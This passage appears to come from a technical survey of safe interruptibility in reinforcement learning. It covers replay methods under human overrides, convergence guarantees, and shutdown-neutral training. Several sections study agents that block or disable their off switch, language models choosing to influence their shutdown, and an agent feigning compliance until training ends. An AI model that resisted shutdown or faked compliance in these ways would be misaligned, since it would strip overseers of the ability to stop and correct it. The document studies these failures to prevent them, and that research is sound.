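A small test used a chain of five states with a reward at one end and a policy that moved towards the reward with 80% probability. Weighting by the policy's own distribution reduced the average error below a set level in 120 steps, while prioritising by error took 182.

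The method would not correct for interruptions as it stands. If an operator keeps interrupting, the recent experience in the fast buffer is as distorted as the older experience in the slow one. In the first loading-bay example, x would supply 58% of both buffers, so the estimated ratio would be 1 for everything. To correct for the interruptions, the designer would have to fill the fast buffer with uninterrupted experience, perhaps from a simulator or supervised test runs. The ratios would then be 0.70/0.58 = 1.2 for x and 0.30/0.42 = 0.7 for y.

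Even then, the ratio network would need to distinguish the bays. If it received only the camera image, its input would be the same for both and it would give them the same weight, so the designer would have to supply another input, such as the robot's logged position. Age-weighted replay does not have this problem, because it uses k instead of the image. But estimated ratios could correct for selection as well as drift, provided that every relevant state appears at least sometimes in the slow buffer.

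### Replay when several agents learn at once

The 2017 proposal was for systems of several agents, where replay poses a further problem. Each independent learner treats the others as part of its environment, so old transitions show how the others used to behave. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) tested two remedies on battles in the game StarCraft with three or five units on each side. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only part of the map.

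The first remedy is an importance weight for the other agents' actions. The learner stores the probability of those actions when they happened. When it replays the transition, it multiplies the update by

(probability under their present policies) / (probability when they acted)

The same formula could correct for interruptions, which Foerster and colleagues did not study. In the game where agents a and b try to match, interruptions at θ = 0.9 cut the chance that b plays 0 from 0.05 to 0.005. If the numerator uses b's own policy and the denominator includes the chance of interruption, each step on which b plays 0 gets a weight of 0.05/0.005 = 10. Agent a then learns what it would have learned without interruptions and can use all the steps, whereas pruning would discard 99% of them.

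Such large weights make learning noisy, because a few transitions dominate the updates. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2. In the matching game, a limit of 2 would make b appear to play 0 about 1% of the time instead of 5%, so most of the bias would remain. In StarCraft, most of the weights became very small late in training, when the agents rarely explored, so few transitions contributed much. The importance weights improved results only slightly with feedforward networks.

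Their second remedy, which they call a fingerprint, adds the training progress and the current exploration rate to the network's input. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training instead of averaging over them. This greatly improved the feedforward networks, and adding importance weights did not improve them further. Recurrent networks gained less, and neither remedy helped them in the battles with three units per side. Foerster and colleagues explain that a recurrent network can often infer how far training has progressed from the agents' movements.

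If a designer added θ to the input during training as a fingerprint for interruptions and set it to 0 afterwards, the network would have to extrapolate to estimate a competent agent's values without interruptions. Because θ rises during training, the only data with θ near 0 would come from the earliest and least competent policies. Including k in the fingerprint would be worse, since the network could use it to predict when the next interruption is due.

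The remedies therefore differ in what the designer has to know and in what they can correct.

| Remedy | What the designer needs | What it can correct | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-weighted replay | When each override ended, and roughly how fast its effects fade | Drift after an interruption | Selection, if interruptions depend on the state |
| Inverse survival weights | The chance of interruption at each step | Selection, where that chance is below 1 | Drift, and large weights |
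| Importance weights in prioritised replay | The sampling probabilities, which the software already has | Bias from favouring large errors | The distortion already in the buffer |
| Estimated density ratios | Uninterrupted experience, and inputs that distinguish the states | Drift and selection | States missing from the buffer |
| Importance weights for other agents | The other agents' action probabilities, then and now | Changes in how the others act, including overrides | Which states the agents visit |
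| Fingerprints | The stage of training | Confusion between old and new behaviour of others | Interruptions, unless the input describes them |

### Robots that learn from human interventions

Robotics researchers also store human interventions and control how often a robot trains on them, but they usually want the robot to learn from the interventions, because the person is showing it how to do the task.

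Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) present a system called Sirius in *Robot Learning on the Job*. A person watches a robot arm and takes over when it is about to fail. The robot is then trained by weighted imitation, copying some recorded actions more strongly than others. Sirius divides the data into four classes.

| Class | Share of the training weight |
|---|---|
| Human interventions | 50% |
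| The 15 robot actions before each intervention | 0 |
| Initial human demonstrations | Same as their share of the data |
| Other robot actions | The rest |

Interventions get half of the total weight, so if they make up 10% of the data, each of their samples gets a weight of 5. The 15 actions correspond to about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. In two simulated tasks, performance was best when interventions had half of the weight, and removing the special treatment of any class made performance worse.

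The zero weight conflicts with the 2017 proposal. If an operator takes over every 60 steps, a cut-off of 50 keeps only the last 10 steps before each interruption, and Sirius would discard all of them. The two methods differ partly because an imitation learner should not copy actions that led to trouble, while a Q-learner estimates the consequences of actions and so needs examples of bad ones too.

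Liu and colleagues also tested which runs to delete when storage is limited. They kept 500 runs, about 15% of the data in one simulated task and 30% in the other. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions was the only strategy that did at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Deleting the runs with the most interventions, which comes closest to the 2017 proposal, did worse. One of their explanations is that frequently interrupted runs cover a wider range of situations.

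That explanation could also matter for Q-learning, because a network that rarely trains on dangerous states may give them the wrong values. But the result is weak evidence against age-weighted replay, because keeping interrupted runs also kept more of the human's actions, which are good examples to copy. Interruptions of the warehouse robot don't provide such examples, since an operator who sends it indoors because of the rain isn't showing it how to carry boxes.

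*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that is closer to Q-learning. It learns Q-values from camera images while a person occasionally takes control of the robot. Half of each training batch comes from a buffer that starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other half from a second buffer of experience gathered during training. If the first buffer held 2,000 transitions and the second 20,000, the learner would use each transition in the first buffer ten times as often as each one in the second.

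Luo and colleagues report nearly perfect success on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data. A deep off-policy learner can therefore do well despite frequent overrides, but these overrides were meant to help the robot succeed, so the result does not show that they left the learned policy unbiased.

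Two systems from 2026 continue this work, but neither is a test of the 2017 proposal. *Res-HIL* (2026) freezes a policy learned by imitation and trains only a correction to it. It stores every transition in an ordinary replay buffer and also puts those from interventions in a second buffer. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and compares its method with HIL-SERL and two other methods on five tasks with a real robot arm.

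Res-HIL also uses the timing of interventions to change the reward. Liu and colleagues had tried something similar with a comparison method that learns values from recorded data. The reward was 1 for success, 0.25 in states where a person intervened, and −0.25 in the states just before. The method performed poorly, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning values from data in which every run eventually succeeded.

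Penalising whatever leads to an intervention could recreate the warehouse problem, as could storing rejected actions with a negative reward. Even if the robot had correctly learned that going outside is worth 1, a penalty of more than 0.8 for each rain shutdown would keep it indoors.

ReF-HIL measures the share of steps on which a person is in control. A falling share normally means that the robot needs less help, but for safe interruptibility it could also mean that the robot has learned to avoid interruptions, as when the warehouse robot stays inside and is never shut down in the rain. ReF-HIL also tests the final policies without human intervention. Such a test would reveal the warehouse robot's mistake if the score included the boxes left outside.

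## What a guarantee for deep networks would have to show

None of the replay methods has a proof that a network will learn the same policy whether or not people interrupt its training. Such a proof first needs a definition of safe interruptibility that a neural network could satisfy. One of the two existing definitions is too strict for this purpose, and the other is too weak.

### The 2016 definition on a network

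The 2016 definition requires the shortfall from the optimal policy to vanish for every initiation function. One such function is I = 0 everywhere, under which nobody interrupts the agent. The definition therefore requires ordinary convergence to the optimal policy, for which deep Q-learning has no general guarantee.

A deep Q-network that earned 95 out of a possible 100 whether or not an operator interrupted its training would fail the definition, even though the interruptions did no harm. A network that earned 95 without interruptions and 40 with them would also fail, so failing the definition doesn't show whether interruptions harmed the network.

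Orseau and Armstrong also compare policies only from situations that the interrupted agent has reached, because an agent in a general environment may make mistakes that it cannot undo. But if a robot has spent nearly all its training indoors, we can infer little from the comparison about what it will do when its owner switches it on outside.

### The 2017 condition on a network

The definition of dynamic safe interruptibility does not involve optimality, so it looks more promising. Its exploration requirement carries over easily to networks, because El Mhamdi and colleagues prove it without any assumption about the update rule. A network would have to use the schedule based on log(t), since nobody can count visits to each state when the states are camera images.

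The other requirement is that the outcome of an update must not depend on θ, given the current Q-values, the state and the action. El Mhamdi and colleagues state this for a lookup table, and the last step of their proof relies on the fact that each update changes only one entry. A network's update changes many values at once. If w stands for all its weights, online Q-learning makes the change

w ← w + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w) ] ∇Q(s, a; w)

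where ∇Q lists how fast Q(s, a) changes with each weight. Once we know w, s and a, only the reward r and the next state s′ are still uncertain, and the environment determines both. Therefore

P(new w | w, s, a, θ) = P(new w | w, s, a)

and the condition holds for a network, provided that we state it for the weights.

Knowing the Q-values alone would not be enough. For example, a tiny network's only Q-value might be the product of two weights, u and v. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) both give a Q-value of 4. If the target is 5 and α = 0.1, the update changes (1, 4) to (1.4, 4.1), which gives a Q-value of 5.74, and (2, 2) to (2.2, 2.2), which gives 4.84. Earlier data, and therefore earlier interruptions, may affect which pair the network has reached. Many networks also train with momentum, a running average of past updates, which the condition would have to include too.

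Even in this form, the condition does not protect the final policy. Let g(w, s, a) be the average change in the weights after an update for state s and action a, and let d(s, a) be the share of updates for that pair. Learning settles where

Σ d(s, a) g(w, s, a) = 0

The 2017 condition ensures that g does not depend on interruptions, but it does not constrain d. This does not matter in a table, because each g changes a different entry, so the terms cannot cancel and the sum is zero only if every g is zero. The terms can cancel in a network, and where they do depends on d.

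El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that their condition keeps the fixed points of the learning rule independent of θ. They use "fixed point" to mean a set of Q-values that the update for every state and action leaves unchanged on average. The robot that could not tell its two loading bays apart has no fixed point, because updates in one bay pull its single value for action a towards 1 and updates in the other pull it towards 0. Their statement is therefore true for this robot only because there are no fixed points that could depend on θ.

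### What a replay buffer does to the condition

With a replay buffer, even the one-step condition can fail. Suppose the same robot currently values action a at 0.5, has just taken it in bay x, and now trains on one past use of a, drawn at random from its buffer. With α = 0.1, a record from x raises the value to 0.55 and one from y lowers it to 0.45. The value rises with probability 0.7 if 70% of the records come from x, but with probability 0.4 if interruptions have cut that share to 40%. The average change is therefore upwards in the first case and downwards in the second, even though the weights, the state and the action are the same.

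The smarter form of replay that El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest as a remedy for networks can therefore violate their own condition. Such a violation is not necessarily harmful. Tabular Q-learning with a replay buffer also violates the condition, because past interruptions affect which entry the learner updates next, but it can still converge to the correct table if it keeps receiving new experience of every entry.

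The condition still fails if s and a refer to the record drawn from the buffer instead of the agent's latest step. El Mhamdi and colleagues do allow agents to learn from a processed version of their experience, but a buffer replays the same outcomes many times, so the outcome of an update still depends on the interruptions. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a learner's value for it started at 0 and is now 0.5. If interruptions have left only one record of the action, the reward in that record must be 1, and the next replay will certainly give 1 again. With 1,000 records, the chance of a 1 would be about one half.

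If we also held the whole buffer fixed, the condition would be true again but nearly worthless. Ordinary Sarsa would satisfy it if it trained on stored records that included the forced next actions, because its updates do not depend on θ given the buffer and the weights. It would still learn to avoid interruptions.

### Limiting the loss in performance

A more useful definition would compare two training runs directly. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π from a fixed set of starting states when nobody interrupts it. Train one learner without interruptions to get a policy π₀, and another with interruptions to get πᵢ. The requirement is that

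J(π₀) − J(πᵢ) ≤ δ

on average over random seeds, for some small tolerance δ. The network that earns 95 in both cases would pass, and the one that drops from 95 to 40 would fail. The loading-bay robot, which earns 0.7 without interruptions in training and 0.6 with them, would fail for any δ below 0.1.

The definition would also have to require that J(π₀) be reasonably high, because a learner that never learns anything has no gap. Even a small tolerance can allow the behaviour we want to rule out. In the off-switch environment, an agent that presses the button to disable its off switch loses only 4 points when nobody interrupts it, so a tolerance of 5 points would accept that agent. A separate test should therefore count how often the agent disables the switch.

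The requirement also cannot hold for every possible operator. Suppose a robot can take a safe job worth 0.5 or go through a door, behind which the reward is 1 in one version of the task and 0 in another. If the operator always stops the robot at the door, the robot collects the same data in both versions and so learns the same policy. A policy that goes through the door with probability p loses 0.5(1 − p) in the first version and 0.5p in the second. At least one of these losses is 0.25 or more, whatever the learning method, while an uninterrupted learner could find the right choice in both versions. A realistic definition must therefore specify how often the operator leaves the agent free to act.

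Under this definition, π₀ cannot do better than the optimal policy, so any theorem that limits how far an interrupted learner falls short of the optimum also limits the gap. Existing results on Q-learning with function approximation are therefore relevant, even though they were not about interruptions.

### Fitted Q-iteration and the need for coverage

Fitted Q-iteration learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In each round, it uses the current Q-values to compute a target for every transition, then fits a new function to all the targets. DQN with a target network is similar, but it fits the targets only partially and keeps adding data.

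Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this method under two main assumptions.

- **Completeness**: whenever the learner can represent a set of Q-values, it can also represent the average targets computed from them.
- **Coverage**: there is a number C such that no policy reaches any state and action more than C times as often as they appear in the data.

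With n independent transitions, the limit on the learned policy's shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C/n).

The two-state example of divergence shows why completeness matters. Its single weight w gives the states the values w and 2w. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards, the average target is 1.8w in both states, but only w = 0 gives both states the same value. If half the data come from each state, the best fit in each round multiplies w by 1.08. Fitted Q-iteration therefore diverges even though the learner can represent the correct values, which are 0, and its data cover both states.

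A bigger network does not automatically satisfy completeness. It can represent more targets, but it can also represent more sets of Q-values, each of which produces new targets to fit. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that coverage and the ability to represent the correct Q-values are not enough in general. In the worst case, any method would need data that grows with the number of states, which is infeasible for camera images. A guarantee for deep networks therefore needs completeness or some other strong assumption.

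Interruptions do not affect completeness, because the average target contains no part of the interruption scheme. They mainly affect coverage. Suppose 5% of a robot's data come from the edge of a cliff, where the operator makes it back away 99% of the time. Any other action at the edge then makes up at most 0.05% of the data. A policy that spent 5% of its time at the edge and always took that action would take it at least 100 times as often as it appears in the data, so C is at least 100. With a C of 100, the robot would need 100 times as many transitions as with a C of 1 to get the same guarantee. If the operator always made the robot back away, C would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

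The tabular theorem requires θ to rise to 1, which makes coverage steadily worse. Under the square-root schedule, with four actions and an operator who tries to interrupt at every visit, the agent explores each action without interruption about 2.4 times on average in its first 10,000 visits to a state. Halving the error would take roughly four times as many such explorations, which would require more than 10¹⁶ visits. This estimate is rough because Chen and Jiang assume independent data from a fixed distribution. But it shows that an agent guaranteed to explore every action infinitely often can still explore very little in a finite training run.

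### Convergence with shared values

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson's *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* proves, without assuming completeness, that a form of Q-learning with linear function approximation converges if it uses a suitably modified target network and a penalty on large weights. In the two-state example with equal shares of data, adding a penalty of η times the squared weight when fitting the targets makes the weight shrink instead of growing by 8% once η exceeds 0.2.

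Interruptions can still change the point to which learning converges. With η = 0.2, the loading-bay robot would value action a at 0.58 when 70% of its data come from bay x and at 0.33 when 40% do. The proof also requires the behaviour policy to keep exploring, but a fully obedient agent stops exploring wherever the operator interrupts it.

In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) come closer to a guarantee about the final policy. They study tables in which states the agent cannot tell apart share one entry, and look for the best policy that depends only on the current observation. Earlier proofs that Q-learning finds this policy required all states that share an entry to have the same optimal Q-values.

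One of their examples is a corridor whose cells all look alike. From the starting position, the agent can go left, which ends the episode with a reward of −1, or enter the corridor. Entering each cell gives a reward of −1, and leaving at the far end gives a reward equal to the number of cells. Walking straight through therefore gives a total reward of 0, which makes it the better choice. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

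To see why, take a corridor of five cells and let q be the share of rightward steps that leave it at the far end. The learned value v of going right inside the corridor then satisfies

v = (1 − q)(−1 + v) + 5q

An agent that walks straight through has q = 1/5, which gives v = 1, so entering is worth −1 + 1 = 0, which is correct. An agent that picks a new action in every cell wanders back and forth near the entrance, so q is smaller. If q = 1/8, v falls to −2, so entering seems to be worth −3 and the agent goes left.

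Eberhard and colleagues propose committed Q-learning, in which the agent keeps its action until its observation changes. In their corridor experiment, repeated with 1,000 random seeds, the method quickly found the best policy. They call a task rewire-robust if the best policy stays the best however we exchange or mix the existing ways into each group of states. They prove that committed Q-learning finds the best policy in every finite rewire-robust task, provided that all episodes eventually end and the agent can choose any action when it enters a group.

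The theorem allows any behaviour policy that meets these conditions, and some interrupted policies do. The operator would have to interrupt only when the agent enters a new group, keep the same forced action until the agent leaves it, and base the decision only on the group. The probability that the agent obeys would also have to stay fixed at a value below 1. An operator who followed these rules would not change the policy the agent finally learns.

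Real operators are unlikely to be so orderly. If an operator had a 10% chance at each step of sending the agent back to the first cell of the corridor, v would fall from 1 to −0.24, even if the agent always chose to go right. Entering would then seem worth −1.24, so the agent would go left instead. The loading bays are not covered either if the operator can influence which bay the robot enters, because the best action depends on how often the robot enters each one.

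Extending the result to deep networks would be a large step, because Eberhard and colleagues assume fixed groups of states, whereas a network learns how to share values between states during training. They also leave open whether the result holds when a task is only approximately rewire-robust, which is probably the best one could hope for in practice.

### Training a disposition towards shutdown

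Designers could train an agent directly to respond to shutdown in the right way, instead of keeping interruptions from affecting what it learns. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events in which it is shut down after the same amount of time. He counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it reliably chooses the first.

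The agent must have some preferences to be useful. Suppose it prefers making $2 to making $1 before a late shutdown. If it were exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and the late one with $1, it would prefer the late shutdown with $2 to the early one, which could give it a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley's agent avoids this because no extra reward would make it reliably choose one shutdown time over another.

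He illustrates the idea with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If the agent leaves the button alone, it earns a reward of 1 at step 1 and has a 90% chance of being shut down at step 2. If it blocks the button, it earns nothing at step 1, but the chance of shutdown falls to 10%. An agent that is still running at step 2 earns 2 more and then shuts down at step 3.

| | Leave the button | Block the button |
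|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 | 2 |

An agent that maximises its average reward blocks the button. Thornley's "Timestep Dominance" principle instead tells the agent to compare its options separately for each shutdown time, and on that comparison leaving the button alone is better. He argues that resisting shutdown always uses some resources, so an agent that follows the principle will never choose to resist. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) derives a related principle, under which the agent maximises expected reward while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is.

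A safely interruptible Q-learner would also leave the button alone, but for a different reason. It values actions as if nobody will stop it, so it compares only the totals in the bottom row, 3 and 2. Neither agent would prepare well for a stop. Thornley counts only reward earned before shutdown, so his agent would have no reason to put down a box that will break when the agent shuts down.

The training method reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports that simple agents trained this way in grid worlds learned both to do their task and to vary the length. In the later experiments with language models, Cullen and colleagues report that the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. However, the average probability of influencing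 shutdown was still 30% for Qwen and 23% for Llama, so a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still do it fairly often.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the method sacrifices performance. In one small grid, an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary learner presses it and collects more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares the coins collected with the most the agent could have collected in an episode of that length. If the short episode yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and the ordinary one 100. So the usefulness gains that Cullen and colleagues report do not show that their agents would collect more coins in total.

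Whether this loss matters depends on what the button represents. People want the agent to give up those coins if the button postpones a shutdown they have asked for, but probably not if it represents ordinary maintenance that keeps a machine running.

The two approaches also differ in what has been proved. Safe interruptibility has theorems about learning, but they cover only tabular learners and an idealised agent that no computer could run. Thornley's arguments concern an agent that already has the right preferences, and only experiments support the claim that training will produce them. Those experiments use neural networks, so they also face a coverage problem, because the preferences have to hold in situations that training never included.

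### Agents that foresee interruptions

A critic could object that neither approach covers an agent that reasons about interruptions in advance. Yudkowsky raised this objection to safe interruptibility, and a theorem for deep networks would not answer it.

The objection is less decisive against Thornley's proposal. The agent in his example knows how likely shutdown is and still leaves the button alone, so foresight alone is not a problem if the agent has the right preferences. A problem arises if the agent can work out what its training is for, because, as Thornley warns, an agent with other goals might pretend to dislike tampering with its button until training is over. He claims that his method largely avoids this, but agents in small grid worlds know nothing about their training, so their behaviour cannot confirm this claim. His principle also permits an agent to prevent shutdown by accident.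 In his example, an agent that wants to make money builds a lemonade stand on top of the shutdown button because that is the best spot for customers.

Foresight could also make an agent more willing to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would cause serious harm, so an agent that takes the request into account may prefer to comply. This would help only if the agent gave weight to that harm, and neither Q-learning under overrides nor training for neutrality teaches it to do so.
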